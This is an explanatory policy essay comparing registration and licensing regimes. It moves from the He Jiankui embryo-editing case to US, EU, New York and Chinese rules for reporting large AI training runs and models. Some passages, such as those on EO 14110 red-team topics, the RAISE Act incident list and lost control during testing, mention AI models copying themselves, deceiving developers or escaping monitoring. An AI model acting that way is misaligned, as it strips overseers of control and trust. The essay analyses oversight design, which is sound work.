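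Pressure from journals might explain why He Jiankui registered at all, since he was preparing a paper. Full compliance would have required an entry by the first half of 2017, giving critics months to object. But an honest entry at that stage might have ended the project, so he had good reason to wait. Funders would have had even less influence than journals, since He said he had paid for the work himself, while the Guangdong investigators said he had raised the money on his own.

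Things might have been worse if journals and registries had refused every late entry. Once He Jiankui had missed the deadline, he would have had nothing to gain from registering, and Regalado would have had no entry to find. A registry that accepts late entries and marks them clearly gets less advance notice but more information. Journals could still refuse the resulting paper.

An authority that licensed projects as Britain's does would have refused He Jiankui's experiment, because British law forbids placing an edited embryo in a woman. Licensing would have worked on a scientist willing to ask for approval. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but Zou and colleagues report that he has not done so because the Russian authorities have not approved it. He Jiankui knew, according to the court, that Chinese rules banned his experiment,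 but he went ahead with false documents, and he could have done the same under a licensing law.

Still, the threat of a long prison sentence for unlicensed work might have deterred Zhang, Qin or other members of He's team. When Porteus, one of He's confidants, heard that an ethics panel had approved the experiment, he had to argue about whether it was right. If China had published a list of licensed projects, he and other confidants could have seen that this one was missing and reported it. This is speculation about people who mostly kept quiet, but reporting a missing licence is easier than accusing a colleague of bad ethics.

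Controlling clinics looks most promising, because He Jiankui could not start a pregnancy without one. The clinic's existing checks failed because they relied on things he could fake. He supplied the people who gave blood for testing and, according to the court, deceived the doctors about the embryos. A stronger clinic licence could require staff to verify each patient's identity when they take blood, confirm research approvals directly with the committee that issued them, and keep a record of everyone who handles an embryo. Clinics could also refuse to implant any embryo that had left their staff's control.

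Such rules would not work if the clinic's own staff helped evade them. Zhang and Qin were embryologists at medical institutions, so they understood the procedures they were breaking. The licensing authority would need to inspect records without warning and hold the clinic liable for its staff. Licensing laboratories would help less, because He Jiankui could edit embryos with inexpensive materials that thousands of researchers use for ordinary work, and a laboratory inspector might not know which embryos were meant for implantation.

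### China's new laws

China has since made the experiment a crime. A December 2020 amendment to the Criminal Law created an offence of illegal genome editing and cloning of embryos, which covers implanting an edited embryo in a person or an animal. Prosecutors no longer have to show that the scientist was practising medicine without a licence. The Civil Code of May 2020 added an article on research involving human genes and embryos. A Biosecurity Law passed the same year allows fines and the loss of professional certificates for prohibited biological research.

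In 2019 China also approved a plan for a national committee on the ethics of science and technology. In February 2023 four government bodies issued measures that extended ethical review, with more attention to gene editing and reproductive technology. The national committee's medical group issued guidelines in July 2024 that forbid any clinical research on heritable editing for now. Under the guidelines, China could consider such research once scientists have resolved the safety issues and there is broad social agreement.

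The criminal law increases the penalty, *F* in the condition *p* × *F* > *g*, but does little to raise the chance of detection, *p*. Zou and colleagues think supervision is still weak. Three main agencies have overlapping duties and none takes the lead, and the rules on assisted reproduction had gone more than 20 years without revision. They recommend putting the National Health Commission in charge of heritable editing because it already oversees fertility clinics, and because embryos need to be examined before implantation and the children followed for years. The commission is also the agency best able to control the step that He Jiankui could not do alone.

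### Companies with plans to edit embryos

In 2025 and 2026, companies announced plans to commercialize embryo editing. An announcement would not put a company on WHO's registry, because the first phase lists only clinical trials already recorded in another registry. A company testing its methods on animals or on embryos in a dish would not appear either. The planned second phase would cover the embryo work, but the company would still have to submit an entry.

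Oversight of a company's embryo research depends heavily on the country where it works. In Britain, the company would need a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority before it began working with embryos, so the authority would know about the project from the start. In the United States, federal money cannot fund research that creates or destroys embryos, but Zou and colleagues report that most states allow laboratory editing with private funds. A private company there could therefore do years of embryo research without any federal grant agency reviewing it.

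An American company that wanted to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo would need the FDA's permission for a clinical trial, but Congress attached a rider to the 2016 budget law that barred the agency from reviewing such applications. A legal scholar interviewed by Scholastica calls this a de facto ban. The rider also prevents the FDA from using an application to examine a company's evidence or set conditions, as a licensing authority would.

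The company could look for a more welcoming country, as He Jiankui did when he considered Thailand. Of the 96 countries in a survey published in 2020, 70 had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. The position in the remaining countries may be open to dispute, and South Africa's May 2024 guidelines have a more encouraging tone than most. WHO's committee wanted the director-general to state that such research should take place only in countries that oversee it, according to The Conversation's *WHO guidelines on human genome editing*. A company that ignored this advice would appear in WHO's registry only if it registered the trial in a registry that supplies WHO with data, and its investors would probably know about the plan long before then.

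## The US reporting rule for large training runs, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them, and proposed that each country keep a register of the largest models. Three months later, President Joe Biden ordered companies to report their biggest training runs, including planned ones. His order lasted less than 15 months, and the permanent rule meant to carry it out seems never to have got past the proposal stage.

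### A registry before a licence

Under the 2023 plan, a developer would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to an office in a department such as Commerce or Energy, without handing over the model or the data. The office would keep the descriptions confidential. The duty would start with models slightly more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, so almost every existing model would be exempt.

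Hadfield and colleagues wanted registration before licensing because nobody, including the companies, yet knew what these models could do. Officials who wrote licence conditions in 2023 would have had to guess which ones mattered. A register would give them evidence and staff who understood the technology, and they could later require licences for particular uses, such as managing a power grid.

The register was also expected to separate careful developers from suspicious ones. Filing would be easy for a company with nothing to hide, so a company that avoided it would give investigators a reason to look more closely. Investigators would still have to find out that the company had a large model.

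The plan would make it illegal to release an unregistered model or use its services. Officials could remove a developer from the register, but only for a deceptive or inadequate filing. A developer that was removed could no longer legally offer its models, just as if it had lost a licence. Officials could not refuse to register a dangerous model if the developer had described it honestly.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out a more detailed design, with Hadfield as one of the authors. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

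- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation;
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data;
- at least 10¹² parameters in use while the model runs;
- at least 10²³ FLOP, if the model was trained mainly on data about a high-risk subject, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or had been shown to make such harm easier.

The developer would file before releasing the model, not before training it. McKernon and colleagues thought that earlier filings would be less reliable, since a developer can't report test results for a model that doesn't exist yet. Many experimental models also never reach the public. They acknowledged that a model could do harm before release if someone stole it or if its developers lost control of it during testing. They noted that American drug companies must register before clinical trials, and pesticide makers before manufacturing. They left earlier filing for the future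 because it would need a much larger government staff.

They called their preferred method of enforcement "injunctive action", although it does not involve asking a court for an injunction. Businesses would have to check that any large model they used was registered, much as American pharmacies must check that a prescription for a controlled drug came from a licensed practitioner. A public search page would show whether a model was registered, but the rest of its entry would be secret. A business that used an unregistered model could be fined, and fines on the developer would be a secondary measure.

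Relying on customers to check the register would save the government from employing many inspectors. It would put real pressure on a company that sells its model to other businesses, but none on a company that trains a model only for its own use, since no customer would be checking the register.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or intending to develop *dual-use foundation models* (Federal Register, 2023). These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons or evading human control.

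The order set compute thresholds to apply until the department set its own. The reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European Union's threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. One reason for a lower threshold of this kind, according to McKernon and colleagues, is that a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

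A company had to tell the government about:

- any training under way or planned, and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's *weights*, meaning its trained parameters, and how the company protected them;
- the results of *red-team* tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, including help with biological weapons, hacking and the model's ability to copy itself.

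The order also applied to hardware. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report where it was and how powerful it was. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Training runs reach only part of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed. At 40 percent, a figure assumed here for illustration, the run would take about 29 days. Officials could therefore have learned from the cluster reports who was able to complete a reportable run within about a month, even if the owner had not announced one.

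Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so he did not need a new law from Congress. The Act helps the president ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. It lets him demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. As with the Weather Modification Reporting Act, the powers the government used were for gathering information.

### What companies filed

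On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. On the same day, Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at a Stanford University event. Soon afterwards, the White House announced that it had invoked the Act to compel reports of "vital information, especially AI safety test results", as quoted in Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024).

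That September, the bureau wrote in a notice in the Federal Register (2024) that it had collected information through the survey, so at least some companies answered. It did not say how many replies it received or describe their contents, and the Defense Production Act restricts publication of what companies submit.

The replies may have been mostly about plans, since the bureau believed that the main threshold was still above "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. That range is strangely wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, though the bureau may have been keeping the companies' answers confidential.

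### The proposed rule of September 2024

The September notice proposed replacing the single survey with regular filings. The filing requirement would apply to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, and to anyone else located in the United States. It would cover universities and research centres as well as companies.

They would have to file if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau kept the order's threshold for a cluster's computing speed but raised the threshold for the network speed between its machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It left biological models to a separate survey.

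A company would first email the bureau to report what it was doing or planning. The bureau would then send detailed questions on the subjects in the executive order and could add others about safety, reliability or national security.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report current activities and plans for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answer the bureau's questions | 30 calendar days after receiving them |
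| Correct an incomplete filing | 14 calendar days after notice from the bureau |
| Clarify an answer | 7 calendar days, unless the bureau allows more |

A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

This timetable would give officials three to six months' notice of a run planned well in advance. If a company decided in January to begin training on 1 September, it would have to report the run in its April filing, which would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then have four and a half months' notice. It might not learn of a run planned at short notice until after training had started. If the company decided on 20 July to start on 1 August, its next filing would be due about 11 weeks after training began, and a fast run could be over by then. Few companies could act that quickly, but one that already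 owned a suitable cluster might.

The proposed rule required companies only to notify the government about a run. It gave the bureau no power to refuse, delay or limit training, and a company could start its run while it was still answering questions.

Most of the bureau's stated reasons for collecting the information concerned supplying the armed forces. It wanted to know whether American companies were building enough of these models, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military equipment. It also wanted to prepare for enemies who might use the models to develop weapons. The proposed section set no penalty of its own for failing to file, so enforcement would have depended on the existing regulations and the Act.

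### Reports from cloud companies

A developer could hide a run from the bureau by leaving it out of an email. The government's companion proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have obtained information from American companies that rent out computing power over the internet, a service known as *infrastructure as a service*, rather than from developers. It was published on 29 January 2024.

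Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) describes two main duties. Cloud companies would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers, as banks do. They would also have to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in training a large AI model usable for cyberattacks. The executive order required these reports to name the customer and disclose that the training run existed.

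The rules would extend to foreign resellers, firms abroad that buy American computing power and rent it to others, because a customer could otherwise avoid the checks by renting from a reseller. The executive order required the department to set standards for resellers' records, including a customer's address, source of payment and the internet addresses used to reach the account.

A rough calculation shows why a cloud company would be hard to fool about the size of a project. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, again an assumed figure. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need:

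10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

This is about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. The cloud company allocates the chips and bills for them, so it has its own records and the customer cannot give it a false count. He Jiankui was able to deceive a fertility clinic because he supplied the people whose blood it tested. To hide the run completely, a cloud customer would need the cloud company to break the law too.

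The customer could still lie about its identity or purpose. A cloud company can see that a customer is using thousands of chips without knowing whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. The customer might also split the work between several providers, although the training would then have to run across separate data centres.

The larger gap was in who the two proposals covered. Developers in the United States would have to report their own runs, while cloud companies would have to report the runs of foreign customers. If an American developer rented chips from an American cloud company, only the developer would have to report the run. The cloud company would report that the cluster existed, which might prompt officials to ask what it was for. If the developer used its own data centre, there would be no cloud company to report the cluster.

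The cloud proposal would have let the government order providers to cut off customers or impose conditions on them if it found that a foreign person or country was using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, according to JD Supra. The orders would have applied only to the customers concerned. This power came from emergency laws on foreign threats, not from the Defense Production Act, and the size of a training run would not have been enough to trigger it.

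### Legal authority, secrecy and burden

The main legal objection was that Biden had stretched a law about production to require disclosure. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, pointed out that the order's testing and reporting requirements rested on a Cold War statute meant for national defence. On this view, Congress had not given the president general power to supervise a new technology.

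The Commerce Department answered much of this in its Federal Register notice. The Act expressly allows the government to demand reports and to study what American industry can do for national defence, and it defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the department argued that it needed to know which models would be available and whether they were safe.

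The department had the better argument for a survey, because the Act explicitly mentions industry studies. Its case for permanent quarterly reports on every very large model, including those with no military customer, was less certain. That question was still unresolved when the order was revoked.

Companies also had reason to worry about their secrets, because a filing could reveal when a company would begin training its next model, how it protected the model and what dangerous things the model could do. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

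That protects a company from publication but not from a spy who breaks into the government's files. McKernon and colleagues wanted strong security for their own registry because test results could show criminals how to misuse a model and a data centre's location could help a saboteur. Secrecy also has a drawback, as the dispute over British animal licences showed. Outsiders could not have checked whether the bureau asked good questions or did anything with the answers.

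The reporting rule looks like a small burden. The bureau estimated that all the new filers together would spend 5,000 hours a year on it. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one person's work every quarter. The bureau described all the companies likely to be affected as well-resourced technology firms, and a business that can buy tens of thousands of chips can easily afford the paperwork.

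McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly filing would put constant pressure on developers without revealing much more about safety, and preferred updates twice a year. But the extra filings would have given earlier notice of planned runs. With two filings a year, each covering plans for the next six months, a company could file in January, decide in February to start training in June, and not report the run until July. Even a run planned long in advance could begin only days after it was first reported, whereas quarterly filing would have guaranteed about three months' notice.

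Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the compute thresholds themselves on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The department had partly anticipated this objection, since the order required it to update the thresholds regularly. Updates could keep the rule from covering smaller companies as computing became cheaper, but the thresholds would still measure computation rather than danger.

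The complaint about burden was stronger against the cloud proposal. Cloud companies would have had to check all their foreign customers, including those who only wanted to host a website, to find the few who might train a huge model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* called the compliance requirements significant and warned that the definition of a reportable model could cover every sufficiently large one, whether or not anyone intended to use it for hacking. The government replied, according to JD Supra's summary, that foreign attackers already threatened critical infrastructure and could use rented American computers to train models that automated their attacks.

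### After the revocation

The September rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws. President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation removed the presidential instruction to collect the reports.

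The cloud proposal rested on two executive orders. The first, of 19 January 2021, required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and Biden's order later added the reports on AI training. A future administration could therefore revive the identity checks without the training reports. Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule.

Trump later considered a different kind of federal reporting. In Section 6 of Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

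In June 2026 Trump signed another order, which encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the White House dropped the 90-day period after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One (2026). The final version also forbids federal agencies from requiring a licence or advance clearance for AI products.

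## AI registers now operating: the EU, New York and China

The US government never made its reporting rule permanent, but the European Union, New York State and China all have laws that put AI developers or their products on an official list. The EU registers the model, New York registers the company, and China registers the service that the public uses. A developer can therefore comply fully in one place while doing work that officials in another would never hear about.

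| Place | What goes on the list | What triggers the duty | When officials first hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A model | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training | Once the developer knows the model will cross the threshold |
| New York | A company | A model above 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | When the company registers, with no separate filing for later training runs |
| China | A public service | The ability to influence public opinion | Before launch, for generative AI |

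### The EU's two-week notification

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The European Commission describes this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes a model is capable enough to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer, or *provider*, of such a model must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

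Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the online copy of the law at ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. The provider must include enough information to show that the model qualifies. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman.

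The words about the future make this a duty to report plans, since a developer can calculate a run's computation beforehand. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission expects providers to estimate the computation before the main training stage begins, and to notify it if the estimate is above the threshold. A company that decides on 1 March to begin a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 1 June would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, 11 weeks before training starts.

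A duty to notify that began only when a run reached the threshold would give much less warning. The 29,000 chips that would take 100 days to perform 10²⁶ operations would reach 10²⁵ in ten days. The company would then have two weeks to file, so it could wait until the 24th day of training to tell anyone.

Providers still have some control over the timing. Managers might discuss a run for months before anyone approves the budget, and the Commission would struggle to prove when they "knew". A company might also plan to stay below the threshold, then add a long stage of refinement that takes the total above it, and so could honestly notify the Commission when training was nearly over.

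### Disputing the classification

A provider can send arguments against the classification with its notification, according to the European Commission's web page *Article 52*. It must show that, because of the model's specific characteristics, the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. For example, a company that trained a model inefficiently might submit test results showing that the model performs far worse than others of its size. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the category.

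The Commission can also designate models on its own initiative if it learns of one with systemic risk that nobody has reported. A model below 10²⁵ FLOP can qualify on other evidence, such as its test results or its number of business users, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models. This power partly makes up for the weakness of a fixed threshold, since a developer with better algorithms cannot be sure of avoiding the rules by using less computation. After a designation, the provider must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

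### What the Commission can do

Providers do not need the Commission's permission to train or release a model. For the first year, the Commission could not fine them under these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, examine a model through a software interface or its source code, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or require the provider to withdraw it. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

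The Commission's power to take a model off the market resembles the power to withdraw a licence, but the Commission would normally use it after release, too late to prevent a theft during development. A company whose model was taken off the market could also keep the weights and run them in another country.

The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear how many models the Commission has been notified of or how many it has listed. For comparison, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. The official list could be shorter even if no company were hiding models, because some models may never have been on sale in Europe and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

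It is less clear whether a company must notify the Commission of a model it uses only internally. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that trained a huge model purely for its own research could therefore argue that it had nothing to notify. The Commission could cite the Act's preamble, which says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But it would first have to know that the model existed, and there would be no product on sale to reveal it.

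### Who must register in New York

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The portal implements the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the state's Department of Financial Services runs the portal.

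*Large frontier developers* must register by 1 January 2027. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines one as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

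The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company based elsewhere can therefore be covered if it offers its model to New Yorkers, and both Infobae and The Paypers name OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must register. A company would not have to register because of a model that it trained in a Texas data centre and kept out of New York. Accredited New York universities are exempt when they do academic research on AI, and so is Empire AI, the state's public-private computing partnership.

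### What New York learns from the form

New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out the minimum contents of the filing. A company must give:

- its identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main office and of each office in New York;
- its owners;
- three people whom officials can contact, in order.

Private companies must disclose everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the company or did so in the previous five years, but publicly traded companies need to name only an owner of 50 percent or more.

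DIGIT can require other information, but the law does not oblige it to ask about models or training runs. A registered company could train several new models without changing its entry. New York will have the developer's ownership and contact details, but it may not know what the developer plans to build. Executive Order 14110, by contrast, had required companies to report planned training runs.

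Companies must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. DIGIT will publish the names of companies that file but keep their contact details private. The list could help customers and journalists notice when a company hasn't filed, if they already know it is large enough to be required to.

The law forbids large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current filing. This is registration rather than licensing, since the section on filing does not let DIGIT reject a complete and truthful statement on the grounds that the company's model is dangerous.

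Registered companies also pay for their own oversight. The department will divide the cost among them pro rata, although the statute does not set the formula. A company cannot avoid its share by staying off the list, because DIGIT can charge it the unpaid amount plus a penalty.

### Reports after registration

New York will get most of its information about danger from separate reports. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights and decides whether to release a model. It must also publish a report with each new model. Every three months, it must send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that each summary is due within 30 days after the quarter ends, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be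 due by 30 April. A developer can agree a different schedule with DIGIT.

These summaries give New York some information about models the company has not released. But they depend on the company's own assessment and could reach DIGIT up to four months after the event.

A *critical safety incident* requires a faster report. The developer has 72 hours from the time it concludes that an incident has happened, or learns enough to believe so reasonably. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law includes four kinds of event:

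- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, a foreign spy's copying of a model's weights would not be a critical safety incident until someone was injured as a result. By then, the state would have lost the chance to prevent the harm.

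The public can also report incidents to DIGIT, so an employee could disclose something the company had left out. DIGIT must review developers' reports but may ignore those from the public. It can pass reports to other agencies. From 2028 it must produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents.

New York has only begun to hire staff to review these filings. Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, was DIGIT's first full-time employee, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Financial regulators with experience of technology and cybersecurity were already helping. The state has launched a research centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists will help test AI systems independently. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what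 companies disclose publicly, so it cannot check an unreleased model that a company describes in a confidential summary.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits of whether companies comply. Neither law creates a company register like New York's.

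### Penalties for staying off New York's list

After giving a company notice and a hearing, DIGIT can impose a civil penalty of $1,000 for each day that the company fails to file or to correct false information. A year without registering would cost $365,000, plus the unpaid share of DIGIT's expenses. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that do not register.

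Under New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the attorney general can seek larger penalties in court, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, misleads people about catastrophic risk, conceals an incident or fails to follow its own framework. National Law Review treats these penalties as separate from the daily penalty. But the daily penalty applies "in addition to any other penalty", so the attorney general could argue that a missing registration is also a failure to send a required document.

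On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI laws, and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit can take a company to court for breaking the safety framework that the company itself wrote. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious company that promises more can therefore be sued over more commitments.

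Smaller frontier developers must report critical incidents and publish basic information about each model, but the attorney general's penalties in the RAISE Act apply only to large developers. A start-up that concealed an incident would break the law but would not face the $1 million penalty.

### China's two registers

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has been responsible for *algorithm filing* since March 2022. The rules cover online services that use algorithms to recommend or generate content and that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launching a service, the provider must file its name, the algorithm's type and purpose, and a self-assessment. Officials then have 30 working days to issue a filing number or explain what is missing. On paper, this is ordinary registration, because the provider files after launching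 the service.

*Generative AI registration* is stricter. It grew out of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures require services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and complete an algorithm filing. In practice, regulators have turned these duties into a review that a company must pass before offering its chatbot to the public.

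The company first assesses its own model. It then applies to the regulator's provincial branch, submitting the results, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials test the model, and the national administration makes the final decision. An app that only connects to a model already on the register can follow a simpler local procedure.

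A technical document from February 2024 describes the assessment. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. When sampled, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second.

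These tests measure what a chatbot tells the public, starting with political content. They would not show whether its developer could lose control of a more capable model or fail to protect the weights. A model that passes every question about Chinese politics could still help a skilled attacker hack into a power company.

Refusing registration has much the same effect as refusing a licence, because an unregistered company cannot lawfully open such a service to the public. An employee of one Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the process took months. The company had to guess what officials wanted and adjust the model until it passed. Officials can also order a provider to suspend its service after registration. Services must display the name and filing number of the registered model they use, so an app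 store or a customer can see if these details are missing.

The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 registered generative AI services at the end of 2024, including 238 registered that year. By 31 March 2025 the total was 346. The lists include only successful applications, so they don't show how many companies failed or gave up. The rapid growth suggests that the review has not kept most companies out, but it gives little indication of how much they had to change to register.

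Training does not trigger either duty. The 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company could train a model of any size, test it for a year and use it to write its own software before the registration rules applied. China has more control over a product's launch than the EU or New York, but less right than either to information about the work that comes before it.

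### Companies or models?

New York's approach follows part of a 2025 proposal by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argued for regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI, and relying less on the properties of each model. The safety of AI development depends in many ways on the company, which decides how to protect weights, who can use an unreleased model and whether employees can raise concerns. Those decisions affect every model it trains.

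A company is also easier to define than a model. Developers constantly update models, combine them and use more computation to run them after training, so officials could spend years arguing about whether a revised model was new or how much computation to count. The company remains the same legal person when its models change. A rule that applies to the company can cover internal research as well as products, and a test based on company size would spare universities and small firms.

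The answer from the other side is that danger can come from somewhere new. The earlier estimate for a run of 10²⁶ operations was 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, which is about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the run would cost:

69 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

A start-up could raise that from investors without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, which the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year while planning to sell no product until it had built a superintelligent system. It is not publicly known whether the company has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. Even if it had, it would not have had to register in New York, because its revenue would have been below the state's threshold.

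The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If a company with no revenue in 2026 began a large training run in January 2027 and earned $2 billion from the model by December, it would become a large frontier developer only on 1 January 2028, about a year after training began. The rule on affiliates would cover a start-up that a rich company controls, but not one whose investors each hold a minority share.

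The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a test that would have worked better here. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models, so the $139 million run would have qualified. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced this test with the revenue test, which narrowed the group of developers with additional duties and brought the law closer to California's.

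Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested a company's spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger, which would also cover a well-funded start-up. The reply is therefore stronger against New York's law than against regulating companies in general. New York also kept the compute threshold, so a company must meet both tests. A company with $20 billion in revenue would not have to register if its largest model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, however dangerous that model was.

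Small developers have a good case for exemption from elaborate safety reports but a weak one for exemption from registration. The form consists mainly of names and addresses, and a company that can pay $139 million for a training run can fill it in. New York could require every frontier developer to register and apply the heavier duties only to those with more revenue.

### Fines for a company with $20 billion in turnover

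The EU and New York differ most in what they can take from a large company that breaks the rules. For one with $20 billion in worldwide turnover, the EU's 3 percent limit gives:

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

| Penalty | Maximum | Share of annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| EU, breach of the rules for general-purpose models | $600 million | 3% |
| New York, attorney general, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
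| New York, attorney general, each later violation | $3 million | 0.015% |
| New York, a full year without registering | $365,000, plus unpaid fees | About 0.002%, before fees |

The company would earn $600 million in about 11 days and $1 million in 26 minutes. Both amounts are maximum fines, and the Commission must keep its fines proportionate to the breach. It has been able to impose them only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how close to the maximum it will go.

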